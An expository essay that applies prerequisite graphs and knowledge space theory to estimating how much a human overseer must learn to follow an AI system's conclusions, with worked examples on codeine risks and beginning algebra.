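# Prerequisite graphs and knowledge space theory as measures of explanatory distance

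## What explanatory distance is and why one would map it

Explanatory distance is the smallest number of things a person must still learn to understand a given conclusion, counting the conclusion itself. It matters for supervising AI systems because a human overseer has to understand a system's conclusions well enough to approve, correct or reject them. A system more capable than its overseer may use ideas the overseer has never met. Education researchers have spent decades mapping which skills learners need before others. With a similar map of the ideas behind a conclusion, one could count the ideas an overseer lacks and estimate how long it would take to learn them.

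Suppose a hospital has an AI system review its prescribing rules, and the system recommends that the hospital stop giving codeine to children after throat surgery. The manager who must sign the change has no medical training. The recommendation rests on four ideas. The body converts codeine into morphine, which provides most of the pain relief. A liver enzyme carries out the conversion. Some children inherit extra copies of the gene for that enzyme, so they get more morphine than expected from an ordinary dose. Too much morphine slows breathing, sometimes fatally. A manager who knows all of this except the part about gene copies needs only a sentence or two of explanation, while one who knows none of it must learn all four ideas and may need an hour with a pharmacist. If the recommendation rested on two hundred unfamiliar ideas, no meeting would be long enough, and the hospital would have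 to train the manager, find a different overseer or accept a signature from someone who does not understand the decision.

### Inferential distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, described much the same gap in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Inferential distance is the number of steps between what a listener knows or accepts and the claim a speaker wants to get across. Yudkowsky observed that explainers underestimate it. When an explanation fails, the explainer has usually gone back one step to fill in background, but the listener needed two or more.

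A biologist may defend evolution to a physicist by saying that it is the simplest explanation. The physicist, who has learned to respect simple theories from the history of science between Newton and Einstein, finds this a strong argument. Someone without that background finds it only mildly interesting, because the biologist hasn't explained why simplicity should count in a theory's favour. Neither notices the gap, so the listener decides that the biologist is infatuated with a pet idea, and the biologist thinks the listener is stupid.

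Yudkowsky traced the habit to human prehistory, when people lived in bands of at most 200, had no writing, and shared the same background knowledge. A person who had found an oasis had to say where it was, but could assume that the others knew what an oasis is and why water is good to drink. Speakers would hardly ever have had to explain two new concepts at once, whereas a result in modern science may lie a hundred steps from anything that everybody knows. The essay offers no data for this account, and the one-step habit itself is Yudkowsky's own impression of explanations that went wrong. People also underestimate how long most jobs will take, and the habit may simply be an example of that. The advice holds under either account. The explainer has to keep going back until the argument starts from something its audience already knows.

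The essay gives no way to tell how far back that is. By December 2010, a contributor to LessWrong, the online forum where the idea had become popular, had complained that the term had no clear mathematical or practical definition and no substantive use in peer-reviewed science. The contributor suggested information theory as a possible remedy, and a reader sketched how it might work. On this account, the distance between a speaker and a listener is large when the speaker thinks a thought is much more likely to produce certain words than the listener thinks it is. Another reader objected that this would only detect misunderstandings of what the speaker meant. A listener can understand a claim exactly and still think it false because they lack the background that makes it plausible.

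The objection is a good one. "Inferential distance" covers both following an argument and believing it, and the objection separates the two. Explanatory distance measures only how much a person has to learn to follow the argument, and someone who has learned all of it can still disagree. An overseer needs that freedom because some of the AI system's conclusions will be wrong.

### Learning hierarchies

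By then, educational psychologists had been counting missing steps for almost fifty years. Around 1960, Robert Gagné was studying programmed instruction, a form of teaching that presents material in small pieces and has learners respond to each. Learners had to construct formulas for the sums of number series, and some did far better than others. Gagné suspected that some learners lacked skills that the program relied on but did not teach. In *Learning Hierarchies*, Gagné (1968) recalled that the difference could have been attributed to intelligence without looking for a more specific cause.

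To find those skills, Gagné started with the final task and asked what a person would already have to be able to do to learn it just from being told how. This gave a short list of simpler skills, and Gagné repeated the question for each of them, and then for the skills below those. The result was a learning hierarchy, an ordered set of skills in which the lower ones help a person learn the higher ones. This one had nine skills below the final task. Several were not part of the theory of number series, but learners needed them to work out a formula from a table of a series' properties. These included locating a number in a table from the letters of its row and column, filling in missing numbers in equations that mix several operations, and picking out the numbers along certain lines drawn across a table. The hospital manager might likewise understand every stated reason about codeine and still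 fail to follow the case for lack of a skill that nobody thought to list, such as reading a table of risks.

Gagné then tested seven learners on all nine skills. Two had every skill but could not do the final task. Two lacked two skills, one lacked three, and two lacked four. Counting the final task, their explanatory distances were 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Gagné taught each learner exactly the skills they lacked, then gave spoken or written directions for the final task but allowed no practice on it. Six of the seven then produced formulas for four unfamiliar series. Seven people are too few to settle much, but an overseer would need the same procedure of listing the steps, finding out which ones a person lacks, and teaching those. By 1974, White and Gagné, in *Past and Future Research on Learning Hierarchies*, thought newer studies were so favourable that research into whether hierarchies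 are valid was virtually over.

Gagné's question also sets the size of a step as whatever a person can learn from being told, without practice, once they have learned the earlier steps. This is close to what Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind, but unlike his version, it is testable.

Some hierarchies failed. With Gagné's help, a student drew one up for teaching fourth graders to forecast the weather from a chart laid over a map of the terrain. Its entries looked sensible, but the children learned little from lessons built on it. Gagné thought this was because the entries described what a child should know, when a hierarchy has to describe what a child can do. Facts can be learned in almost any order, or looked up, but skills build on one another and "have to become 'built-in.'" He offered this explanation only after the failure, and admitted that he had no satisfactory list of forecasting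 skills to replace the original entries. The distinction still matters for an overseer, because the reasons behind an AI system's conclusion usually come as a list of statements, like the entries in the failed hierarchy.

Gagné also conceded that a hierarchy describes what will most probably help a whole group of learners when only their starting skills are known. An individual may skip a step, or get past it with a skill from a quite different field. Any count of missing steps will therefore be too high for some people.

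### From a score to a knowledge state

A hierarchy is of little use without a way to record what a particular person can do, and an ordinary test score records this poorly. Scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, run from 200 to 800 in multiples of ten, so the test sorts everyone who takes it into 61 classes. Two people in the same class may know quite different things. The mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the cognitive scientist Jean-Claude Falmagne thought this far too coarse, and doubted that a number could measure competence at all. *Spaces for the Assessment of Knowledge* (Doignon and Falmagne, 1985) instead treats a field of knowledge as a large collection of questions and describes a person by the exact subset they can solve, which is called their knowledge state. The paper founded knowledge space theory, the mathematics behind the tutoring system ALEKS.

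The unit of knowledge space theory is the item, a type of problem (Doignon and Falmagne, *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, 2015). For example, "Write the equation of a line, given its slope and one point on it" is an item, and finding the line with slope 6 through the point (−3, 2) is one instance of it. A person has mastered an item when they can solve its instances in general, which fits Gagné's insistence on what people can do.

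*Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990) works through a small example of five school mathematics problems, four of which are enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

| Item | Instance | Immediate prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 378 × 605 | none |
| Decimals | 58.7 × 0.94 | whole numbers |
| Fractions | multiply two simple fractions | none |
| Ages | Gwendolyn's age is a fraction of Rebecca's, Rebecca's is a fraction of Edwin's, and Edwin is 20. How old is Gwendolyn? | decimals, fractions |

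A prerequisite is an item that a person must master before mastering another. If one draws an arrow from each item to the items that require it, the result is a prerequisite graph:

whole numbers → decimals → ages ← fractions

Four items have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, but the arrows rule out most of them as knowledge states. For example, nobody should be able to solve the ages problem but fail at fractions. Seven states remain: nothing; whole numbers; fractions; whole numbers and fractions; whole numbers and decimals; whole numbers, fractions and decimals; and all four items.

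Suppose Anna and Ben can each solve one of the four problems, so their scores are equal. Anna can multiply whole numbers and Ben can multiply fractions. If the conclusion they need to follow is an instance of decimals, Anna has one item to learn and Ben has two, since he also lacks whole numbers. If the conclusion is the ages problem, both have three items to learn, though not the same three. We can count the items a person still needs from their knowledge state, but a score doesn't show which items are missing.

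The example also shows that an arrow doesn't always mean one skill is needed to learn another. The ages problem contains no decimals. Falmagne and colleagues drew that link because a student who solves the ages problem can very probably multiply decimals too, which is a fact about students and the order in which schools teach them. They acknowledged this, noting that an American who can name five of the nine Supreme Court judges almost certainly knows who the vice president is, though the two have no logical connection. Such links are excellent for designing a short test because they reduce the number of questions, but they are risky for estimating how much someone has to learn. Nobody needs to learn the vice president's name to learn the judges' names, and an overseer might be able to learn the ages problem without learning decimals, in which case the count of three is one too many.

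Another weakness of a plain graph of arrows is that it allows only one set of prerequisites for each item. A student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns may have learned to do so through determinants, by inverting a matrix, or by adding and subtracting equations. Falmagne and colleagues called the assumption of a single set "certainly absurd in general", and for their own arithmetic problems they adopted a looser structure in which a student can reach decimals from either whole numbers or fractions. On that map Ben is one item away from decimals instead of two, although neither he nor the problem has changed.

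Real maps are much larger. The ALEKS map for beginning algebra has about 650 items and many millions of possible states, so nobody can list the states by hand as one can with four items.

### The estimate

With these terms, the time an overseer needs in order to follow a conclusion is a sum over the missing items. Write $M$ for the smallest set of items the overseer still has to learn, the conclusion included, and $t_i$ for the time that item $i$ takes. Then

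$$T = \sum_{i \in M} t_i \approx |M| \times \bar{t},$$

where $|M|$, the number of items in $M$, is the explanatory distance and $\bar{t}$ is the average time per item. For the hospital manager who knows nothing about codeine, $M$ has five members: the conversion into morphine, the enzyme, the gene copies, the effect on breathing, and the recommendation. At an assumed twelve minutes each, the manager needs an hour.

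The estimate needs four things. First, it needs a map of the items behind the conclusion, with alternative routes marked, since Ben's case shows that the count depends on them. Second, the links on the map must be real, meaning that people who lack the lower item fail to learn the higher one. If the manager could accept the point about gene copies without first hearing about enzymes, the hour would shrink to 48 minutes. Third, it needs the overseer's knowledge state, because two managers with the same job title may differ on most of the list. Fourth, it needs a learning speed, which requires records of how long people take to learn comparable items.

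Errors in the item count and the time per item multiply. If the true count is twice the estimate and the true time per item is three times the estimate, a predicted hour becomes six. The result also depends on how finely the subject is divided. One pharmacist might split the enzyme step into three smaller ones, which would raise the count and lower the time for each. The total stays the same only if the time per item was measured on items of the same size. The calculation also leaves out forgetting, which hardly matters over five items in an afternoon but could matter a great deal over two hundred, where an overseer may have forgotten some of the early ones before reaching the conclusion.

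## Counting the missing steps in a knowledge space

The time estimate starts from $M$, the smallest set of items that the overseer still has to learn. $M$ is easy to see on a map of four arithmetic problems, but finding it on a map with hundreds of items and several routes to many of them requires a formula and a proof that no shorter route exists. Both follow from two conditions on the map.

### Knowledge structures, knowledge spaces and learning spaces

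Doignon and Falmagne define a knowledge structure on the set $Q$ of all items in a subject as a family $\mathcal{K}$ of subsets of $Q$, called knowledge states. The family must include the empty set, for a person who has mastered nothing, and $Q$ itself, for a person who has mastered everything. This definition is loose enough to allow a structure with only those two states, in which people know either all of algebra or none of it.

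A knowledge space is a knowledge structure that is closed under union, meaning that if $K$ and $L$ are states, $K \cup L$ is also a state. If Anna can multiply whole numbers and Ben can multiply fractions, it must be possible for one person to do both.

A learning space is a knowledge structure that satisfies two axioms, which Eric Cosyn and Hasan Uzun of the ALEKS team introduced. The axiom of learning smoothness applies to any two states $K \subset L$. There must be a chain of states

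$$K = K_0 \subset K_1 \subset \cdots \subset K_p = L \quad \text{with} \quad |K_i \setminus K_{i-1}| = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

In words, a person in state $K$ can get to $L$ by mastering one item at a time. The axiom of learning consistency applies to the same two states and any item $q$:

$$\text{if } K \cup \{q\} \in \mathcal{K}, \text{ then } L \cup \{q\} \in \mathcal{K}.$$

In words, if someone who knows less can learn $q$ next, so can someone who knows more.

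Doignon and Falmagne give small families that satisfy one of the two axioms, smoothness and consistency, but not the other. For four items $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, let the states be $\varnothing$, $\{c\}$, $\{d\}$, $\{c,d\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,b,d\}$ and $Q$. This family is closed under union, so it is a knowledge space. But smoothness fails because $a$ and $b$ appear only together, so nobody can learn one before the other. Now let the states be $\varnothing$, $\{a\}$, $\{d\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{c,d\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{b,c,d\}$ and $Q$. Consistency fails because a beginner can start with $d$, but someone who has learned only $a$ cannot learn $d$ next, since $\{a,d\}$ is not a state.

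Failures of smoothness are often easy to fix. If people can only learn two items together, the mapmaker can treat them as one. *Knowledge Space Theory* (Stahl and Hockemeyer, 2026) describes an R package that finds such bundles and merges each into a single item. Consistency is a stronger assumption about people. It would fail for an overseer who, after training in an old theory, could no longer learn its replacement, though a beginner could. It would still hold if the overseer only found the new theory harder than a beginner does, because the axiom concerns whether a person can learn an item, not how much effort it takes.

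Learning spaces are the same thing as antimatroids, a structure mathematicians had already named. An antimatroid is a finite family of sets, closed under union, in which every nonempty set contains an element whose removal leaves another set in the family. A short proof of the equivalence follows.

If the two axioms hold, the family of states is closed under union. For any two states $K$ and $L$, smoothness lets us build $L$ from the empty set one item at a time. We can then add the same items to $K$ in the same order, skipping any it already contains. By consistency, each addition produces another state, and the last is $K \cup L$. Smoothness also gives a chain from the empty set up to $K$, so removing the last item of that chain from $K$ leaves a state.

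In an antimatroid, if $K$, $L$ and $K \cup \{q\}$ are states and $K \subset L$, then the union of $K \cup \{q\}$ and $L$, which is $L \cup \{q\}$, is also a state. This gives consistency. For smoothness, we can remove items from $L$ one at a time, leaving a state after each removal, until nothing remains, and then add the items to $K$ in reverse order. Every set formed this way is the union of $K$ and one of those states, so it is also a state. Each is at most one item larger than the one before, and the last is $L$.

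The equivalence also gives a quick test for a proposed map with finitely many items. Every nonempty state must contain an item whose removal leaves another state, and whenever a person can learn either $q$ or $r$ next, the map must also contain the state with both added.

### Why single arrows are not enough

A prerequisite graph determines a family of states, where a state is a set of items that contains all the prerequisites of every item in it. The union and intersection of any two states are also states. Conversely, Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1937 that every family closed under union and intersection comes from exactly one prerequisite relation. In that relation, $p$ is a prerequisite of $q$ exactly when every state that contains $q$ also contains $p$. When no two items always appear together, the relation is a partial order, meaning that it has no loops but may leave some pairs of items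 unordered.

Closure under intersection is implausible for real learners. On the looser arithmetic map, a student can reach decimals from either whole numbers or fractions, so {whole numbers, decimals} and {fractions, decimals} are both states. Their intersection, {decimals}, is not a state, because every student who reaches decimals has already learned whole numbers or fractions.

The computer scientist David Eppstein, who described the algorithms behind ALEKS, knew of no natural way to interpret this condition in terms of learning. The 2006 version of ALEKS still used it, according to his *Learning Sequences* (2008). It stored each subject as a partial order, which let a student's own computer work through the possible states quickly. Eppstein pointed out two drawbacks. Forcing several routes into one set of prerequisites adds states that no student is in, which can lengthen the assessment.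 More seriously, the system may classify a student as ready for an item when the student is not.

An overseer may get a count that is too high or too low, depending on how the mapmaker combines several routes into one set of arrows. If the mapmaker records only one route, the count is too high for people who arrived by another, as it was for Ben. If the mapmaker keeps only the prerequisites that all routes share, the count is too low. The mapmaker would then drop the arrows to decimals from both whole numbers and fractions, so someone who knew no arithmetic would seem to be one step away from decimals instead of two.

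### Atoms and surmise systems

Listing the routes separately solves this. An atom at an item $q$ is a state that contains $q$ and has no smaller state inside it that also contains $q$. On the looser arithmetic map, decimals has two atoms, {whole numbers, decimals} and {fractions, decimals}. On a map closed under intersection, each item $q$ has exactly one atom, because the intersection of all the states containing $q$ is itself a state.

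A surmise system is a list that assigns to each item one or more sets of items, its clauses. Within a clause a learner needs everything, but any one clause will do. The list has to satisfy three conditions:

- Every clause for $q$ contains $q$.
- If a clause for $q$ contains another item $r$, then some clause for $r$ fits inside it, so that no route takes an item for granted without covering how to reach it.
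- No clause for $q$ contains another clause for $q$, since the larger one would include unnecessary items.

Doignon and Falmagne proved in 1985 that surmise systems and knowledge spaces on a finite set of items correspond one to one. The atoms of the space are the clauses of the surmise system. This extends Birkhoff's theorem to prerequisite maps in which an item can be learned by alternative routes. Every state is a union of atoms, so a computer only has to store the atoms.

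The list also shows whether a knowledge space is a learning space, which is the case exactly when no set is a clause for two different items. In one of Doignon and Falmagne's examples, $\{a,b,c\}$ is a clause for both $b$ and $c$. A person who has mastered only $a$ can reach that state only by learning $b$ and $c$ at the same time.

### The distance formula

Write $\sigma(q)$ for the set of atoms at $q$. For a person in state $K$, the explanatory distance to a conclusion $q$ is

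$$d(K,q) = \min_{A \in \sigma(q)} |A \setminus K|.$$

That is, take each atom at $q$, count the items in it that the person lacks, and keep the smallest count.

To see that this many items are enough, let $A$ be the atom with the smallest count. Since the family is closed under union, $K \cup A$ is a state, and it contains $q$. By smoothness, the person can reach this state from $K$ by learning the items in $A \setminus K$ one at a time.

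The person cannot reach $q$ by learning fewer items than the formula gives. Let $L$ be any state that includes everything in $K$ and also contains $q$. Because the number of items is finite, $L$ includes a minimal state $B$ containing $q$, which is an atom. To get from $K$ to $L$, the person must learn everything in $B \setminus K$, which is at least as many items as the minimum over all such atoms.

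The proof uses smoothness only in its first half. In a knowledge space that is not a learning space, the count is still correct, but the person may have to learn some of the items together.

This distance differs from the usual distance between two states. Falmagne (2008), in *Projections of a Learning Space*, counts the items that belong to exactly one of the two states. By that measure Anna and Ben are two apart in either direction. This is a sensible way to measure how much two people's knowledge differs, but if an expert knows a thousand things that an overseer does not, it counts all of them, even though only three may bear on the conclusion.

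Bahar Taşkesen of the University of Chicago derives almost the same quantity in a different way in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026), starting with rules such as "whoever has mastered addition and arrays can learn multiplication". If a learner can reach only finitely many concepts, the sets of concepts they can acquire one at a time under such rules form a learning space on top of what they knew at the start. Conversely, every learning space comes from some set of rules. Taşkesen defines the structural distance to a concept as the length of the shortest route to it that follows the rules. Each lesson adds at most one concept, so no teacher can finish in fewer lessons than that. If the learner knows what the goal is and a lesson exists for every concept, that many lessons are also enough. Under those conditions, the best achievable probability of success jumps from zero to one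 when the number of lessons reaches the structural distance.

The sudden jump depends on the strong assumption in Taşkesen's model that a lesson has no effect on a learner who lacks its prerequisites, however many times it is rephrased. Taşkesen notes that a real student can copy down a formula and understand it later. Similarly, an overseer might read an AI system's whole argument, follow a third of it, and then learn the missing background. They must still master the same items, but they may need less teaching than the model implies.

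The formula is easy to apply once someone has listed the atoms, but the list can be very long. Suppose an item has ten prerequisites and there are two ways to learn each of them. Twenty-one rules describe the situation, but the item may have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ atoms. Working directly from the rules saves space but makes the minimum harder to find. *Assembly in Directed Hypergraphs* (2025) notes that the equivalent problem for graphs whose arrows can start from several points at once is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard because routes can overlap. The shortest routes to two prerequisites may have no items in common, while two slightly longer routes share most of their items and need fewer in total. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, though, and the minimum may be much easier to find in a map of real school subjects.

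### Ten items from beginning algebra

Doignon and Falmagne illustrate the theory with ten items from the ALEKS map for beginning algebra. The right-hand column of the table restates their atoms as requirements.

| | Item | What a person must master first |
|---|---|---|
| c | Plot a point on a graph | nothing |
| g | Multiply a decimal by a whole number | nothing |
| i | Fill the blank in a pair of equivalent fractions | nothing |
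| h | Add integers | g or i |
| a | Simplify a quotient of expressions with exponents | g, h, i |
| b | Multiply two binomials | g, h, i |
| j | Graph an integer function | c, g, h, i |
| f | Graph a line from its equation | c, g, h, i, and either j or both a and b |
| d | Write the equation of a line from its slope and one point | c, g, h, i, j, and any two of a, b, f |
| e | Solve an advanced word problem with a system of linear equations | all the others |

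Ten items have 1,024 subsets, of which 34 are states. The proportion shrinks quickly as maps grow. In an extract with 37 items, 4,615 of about 137 billion subsets are states. Of these states, 217 contain 25 items, so a test score of 25 would leave 217 possible states.

Suppose one person has mastered items c, g, h, i and j and needs to follow a conclusion that is an instance of item d. Another person has mastered only g, h and i and needs to follow one that is an instance of f.

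| Person's state | Goal | Atom at the goal | Items still missing | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c, g, h, i, j} | d | {b, c, d, f, g, h, i, j} | b, f, d | 3 |
| {c, g, h, i, j} | d | {a, c, d, f, g, h, i, j} | a, f, d | 3 |
| {c, g, h, i, j} | d | {a, b, c, d, g, h, i, j} | a, b, d | 3 |
| {g, h, i} | f | {c, f, g, h, i, j} | c, j, f | 3 |
| {g, h, i} | f | {a, b, c, f, g, h, i} | a, b, c, f | 4 |

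The person who needs d must learn three items, whichever route they take. The person who needs f must also learn three if they go through graphing integer functions, but four if they go through exponents and binomials.

A plain prerequisite graph that keeps only what all routes share gives smaller numbers. Every route to f passes through c, g, h and i, so the person who has g, h and i appears to lack only c and f, a count of 2. The error is worse for d. A learner needs two of a, b and f, but no single one of them is on every route, so the graph has no arrow from any of them to d. The person who has c, g, h, i and j appears to be one step away when the true distance is three. A tutor who relied on the graph would begin teaching line equations two items too early, which is the mistake Eppstein warned of. The graph also allows 43 sets, nine of which are not among the 34 states on the original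 map. One of the nine contains only integer addition, although the original map requires mastering either decimals or equivalent fractions first.

A graph of this kind can undercount the missing steps but never overcount them, because the items that all atoms share are part of every atom. Undercounting is the dangerous error for someone deciding whether an overseer can learn enough in the time available, because it makes the overseer appear to have less to learn.

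The requirements for d are odd, however. The example in the first section was a line with slope 6 through the point (−3, 2). One writes $y = 6x + k$, substitutes the point to get $2 = -18 + k$, and finds $y = 6x + 20$, without dividing powers or multiplying binomials. Like the link from decimals to the ages problem, the requirement may only reflect the order in which schools teach. If so, an overseer who just wanted to write the equation of a line might need fewer than three steps. The formula would still count the extra steps, because it finds the shortest route on the map as drawn.

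An overseer usually judges more than one conclusion. For two conclusions $q$ and $r$, the number of missing items is the smallest value of $|(A \cup B) \setminus K|$, where $A$ is an atom for $q$ and $B$ is an atom for $r$. An overseer who knows {g, h, i} needs three more items for f alone and five for d alone. Both together need five rather than eight, because one of the shortest routes to d includes f and everything needed for it. The first conclusion in an unfamiliar field may therefore require many more new items than the tenth.

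### The outer fringe

The items at distance 1 are those that a person is ready to learn next. Together they form the outer fringe of the person's state:

$$K^{\mathcal{O}} = \{q \in Q \setminus K : K \cup \{q\} \in \mathcal{K}\}.$$

For {c, g, h, i, j}, the outer fringe is {a, b, f}. The inner fringe, which consists of the items whose removal leaves another state, contains only j. Eppstein describes the inner fringe as the items that a student may have learned most recently or grasps least firmly.

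No two states of a learning space have the same pair of fringes (Doignon and Falmagne's Fringe Theorem). A person's state may contain hundreds of items, but anyone who knows the learning space can reconstruct that state from its two fringes, which are short lists.

The outer fringe alone identifies the state. Suppose two different states $K$ and $L$ had the same outer fringe, and suppose $L$ contains an item that $K$ lacks (if not, swap their names). Their union is a state, and by smoothness a person can get from $K$ to $K \cup L$ one item at a time. The first item added belongs to both $L$ and the outer fringe of $K$, so it also belongs to the outer fringe of $L$. This is impossible, because an outer fringe contains only items the person has not yet mastered.

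In a learning space, a learner who has not yet mastered everything is always ready to learn something new. *A representation of antimatroids by Horn rules* (2015) gives this as a reason for building educational systems on antimatroids, since such a system can always find something suitable to teach next.

A learner may be ready for an item that doesn't bring them closer to their goal, though. The outer fringe of {g, h, i} is {a, b, c}. For someone who wants to reach f, learning c shortens the distance from three to two. Learning a leaves it at three, because the route through j is no shorter and the route through a and b is now the same length. A tutoring system that covers a whole course can let students pick freely from the fringe, since they will eventually need every item in it. An overseer with only an afternoon also needs the distance formula to choose among those items.

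Researchers now also use the outer fringe as an answer key for testing language models. In *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, Steiner and Hochweber (2026) used four small maps of linear functions from Swiss secondary schools, with 23 tasks and 50 states in total. They gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a list of tasks and the ones a student had mastered, and asked for every task the student could learn next and no others. The models got the whole set right 61.3% of the time with only descriptions of the tasks, and 62.8% when also told to work out the prerequisites first. Their accuracy rose to 96.3% when the prompt included the prerequisites, and to 98.2% when it listed all the states.

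Part of the gap between 61% and 96% comes from local convention. Some of the Swiss prerequisites reflect the order in which a curriculum introduces the topics rather than the mathematics, and a model cannot be expected to guess that order. The answer key also comes from plain arrows, so it cannot represent alternative routes. Even so, a system that explains a conclusion to an overseer should not have to guess the next step. As Steiner and Hochweber observe, an ordinary calculation gives the exact answer once the prerequisites and the person's state are known.

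### One learner or several

A person learning alone has to work through every missing item, one after another. When several people learn different items at the same time, the length of the longest chain matters, where a chain is a series of missing items in which each requires the one before.

The hospital manager who knew nothing about codeine must first learn about its conversion into morphine, then the enzyme, then the gene copies and finally the recommendation. The manager can learn about morphine's effect on breathing at any point before the recommendation. There are therefore five missing steps, and the longest chain has four. If a colleague learns about breathing in the meantime, and the manager can rely on the colleague for that part, the manager needs 48 minutes instead of the hour it would take alone. Adding more colleagues would not reduce the time further.

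The route with fewer items can have the longer chain of prerequisites. From {g, h, i} to f, the route through j has three items, each depending on the one before, so its longest chain is three. The route through exponents and binomials has four items, but a, b and c do not depend on one another. Three people could learn them at the same time, leaving only f, so the longest chain is two. A single learner would do better going through j, but a group that could pool its knowledge would finish sooner by the other route.

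Pooling is the weak point, because closure under union guarantees that one person could know everything the members of a group know between them, but not that the group can do what that person could do. On the map, someone taking this route is ready for f only after personally mastering a, b and c, even if a colleague has mastered binomials. The count is the right measure for an overseer who has to understand a conclusion before signing it. The longest chain is relevant only if the hospital will let several people each vouch for a part. Structural distance is defined as a count of every concept on the route, although Taşkesen sometimes calls it "depth", which might suggest the longest chain.

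Suppose an organisation has a budget for thirty lessons to divide among five potential overseers, each ten items away from understanding a conclusion. In Taşkesen's model, giving each person six lessons would leave all five unable to follow the conclusion, while giving three of them ten lessons each would produce three competent overseers. The model probably exaggerates the contrast, since someone who has learned six of the ten items may at least be able to ask good questions. But five people who each understand most of the argument may be of little use if the task is to approve or reject the conclusion.

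A single explanation for everyone can also be much longer than the one each learner needs. Taşkesen proved that for any number $k$ of learners and any distance $L$ of at least two, there is a case in which each learner needs only $L$ lessons but a common course needs $k(L-1)+1$. With three learners who are each five lessons from the goal, that is 13 lessons instead of five. In this construction, each learner has a separate chain of prerequisites that is useless to the others, and only the final lesson serves everyone. Three people from the same profession would share far more of their missing prerequisites. A doctor, a lawyer and an accountant on the same review board might share far fewer, and one written explanation for all three would have to include background that two of them find irrelevant.

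### Forgetting, unequal steps and half-learned items

Like the time estimate, the formula leaves out forgetting. In the proof, each state on the learning path contains the one before it, and Taşkesen's model has the same limitation. If an overseer forgets items, the distance still gives the number of different items to learn, but the overseer will have to relearn some of them.

The formula also gives every item the same weight. Taşkesen's theorems hold whether a concept is as small as the fact that zebras are animals or as large as the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is convenient for proving theorems and awkward for estimating hours. When items take different times, one can add up times instead of counting items. With $t_i$ as before, the shortest learning time is

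$$T(K,q) = \min_{A \in \sigma(q)} \sum_{i \in A \setminus K} t_i,$$

and the proof carries over unchanged. This is safer than finding the smallest set $M$ first and timing it afterwards, because the route with the fewest items may not be the quickest. Suppose the person in state {g, h, i} would need an hour to learn how to graph integer functions, but only fifteen minutes each for exponents and binomials. Items c and f are on both routes, so the comparison is between one hour for j and half an hour for a and b. The route with four items is half an hour faster than the route with three. To use this version, one needs a time for each item, where the simpler estimate needs only an average.

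Finally, the map counts each item as either mastered or missing, though a person can know an item partly. An overseer might add integers correctly except when both are negative, or remember that a gene affects codeine but not how. If the map counts such an item as missing, the estimate includes a full lesson when a reminder might be enough. If it counts the item as mastered, the estimate includes no time for it, and the overseer may fail at the next step because of the gap. One half-learned item hardly affects the count, but a person returning to a subject after ten years may have dozens, and their count could be badly wrong even if the map's items and prerequisites are all correct.

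## Drawing the map from experts and learners' answers

The distance formula needs a complete list of the possible knowledge states, or a set of rules that generates them. Experienced teachers know a lot about which skills depend on which, but they cannot write down thousands of states. Knowledge space theorists therefore ask teachers simpler questions and compute the states from the answers.

### The QUERY procedure

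Falmagne and colleagues describe a procedure called QUERY, in which an expert answers one type of question. If a student has just failed every item in some set $A$, is it practically certain that the student will also fail item $q$? The expert disregards careless errors and lucky guesses when answering.

Only a yes answer rules out any sets. It rules out every set that contains $q$ but nothing from $A$, because a person in that state would fail everything in $A$ and still solve $q$. Koppen and Doignon (1990) proved that the answers to all such questions determine a knowledge space exactly.

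With $m$ items on the map, $A$ can be any nonempty set of the $m-1$ items other than $q$. This gives $2^{m-1}-1$ questions for each $q$, and

$$m\,(2^{m-1}-1)$$

questions altogether. Five items give 75 questions and ten give 5,110. For the 650 items of beginning algebra, the number has 199 digits.

Most answers follow from earlier ones. Take the four arithmetic items from the first section and the fifth from the original example, which asks for 30% of 34. The expert first considers a student who fails the whole-number item, and judges that this student must also fail the ages problem but need not fail the items on decimals, fractions or percentages.

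That yes removes 8 of the 32 subsets. It also answers seven more questions, because a student who fails whole numbers along with something else will still fail the ages problem. Another six answers follow by contradiction. For example, if failing the ages problem meant failing decimals, then failing whole numbers would also mean failing decimals, which the expert has just denied. Four answers from the expert have now settled 17 of the 75 questions. A consistent expert needs to answer only 29 to finish this map. The list of 15 states is already correct after the twentieth answer, but it takes nine more noes to confirm it.

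Falmagne and colleagues also report a larger case, in which a teacher answered questions about 24 high school algebra problems. The problems have over 16 million subsets, and about 200 million questions are possible. Of the 552 questions in which $A$ is a single item, the teacher had to answer 196, and the answers left 949 states. Questions with larger sets reduced the number of states to 312. The teacher spent about seven hours in total.

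Questions about single items cannot reveal alternative routes. On the looser arithmetic map, failing just whole numbers or just fractions doesn't mean failing decimals, but failing both does. An expert who answers only single-item questions therefore produces a plain prerequisite graph, which undercounts the missing steps. For the ten algebra items, perfect answers to all 90 single-item questions would give the graph with 43 sets, nine of them false. Six yes answers about pairs of items are enough to remove all nine:

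| A student who fails both of these | will also fail |
|---|---|
| multiplying decimals, equivalent fractions | adding integers |
| exponents, graphing integer functions | graphing a line |
| binomials, graphing integer functions | graphing a line |
| exponents, binomials | writing the equation of a line |
| exponents, graphing a line | writing the equation of a line |
| binomials, graphing a line | writing the equation of a line |

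The last three answers correct the graph's worst error, its undercount for writing the equation of a line.

### Replacing the expert with students' answers

Doignon and Falmagne report that experts give useful answers about single items but less reliable ones about larger sets, which are the questions that matter for alternative routes. This is plausible, because a teacher has met many students who could not multiply decimals, but may not remember any who failed both decimals and equivalent fractions and then tried to add integers.

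Answers vary even for questions about a single item. Falmagne and colleagues warn that one expert may interpret "practically certain" differently from day to day, and that several experts will almost certainly produce different maps. The shortcuts that reduce the number of questions also spread mistakes. If the yes about whole numbers and the ages problem had been wrong, the procedure would still have discarded eight sets and inferred 13 other answers from it.

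In *A Practical Procedure to Build a Knowledge Structure*, Cosyn and Thiéry (2000) identified this sensitivity as one difficulty with relying on an expert, along with the possibility that the expert's map differs greatly from the one that fits the students. They proposed first catching the expert's careless answers, then correcting the map using assessments of many students. In their simulations, each stage could recover the correct structure.

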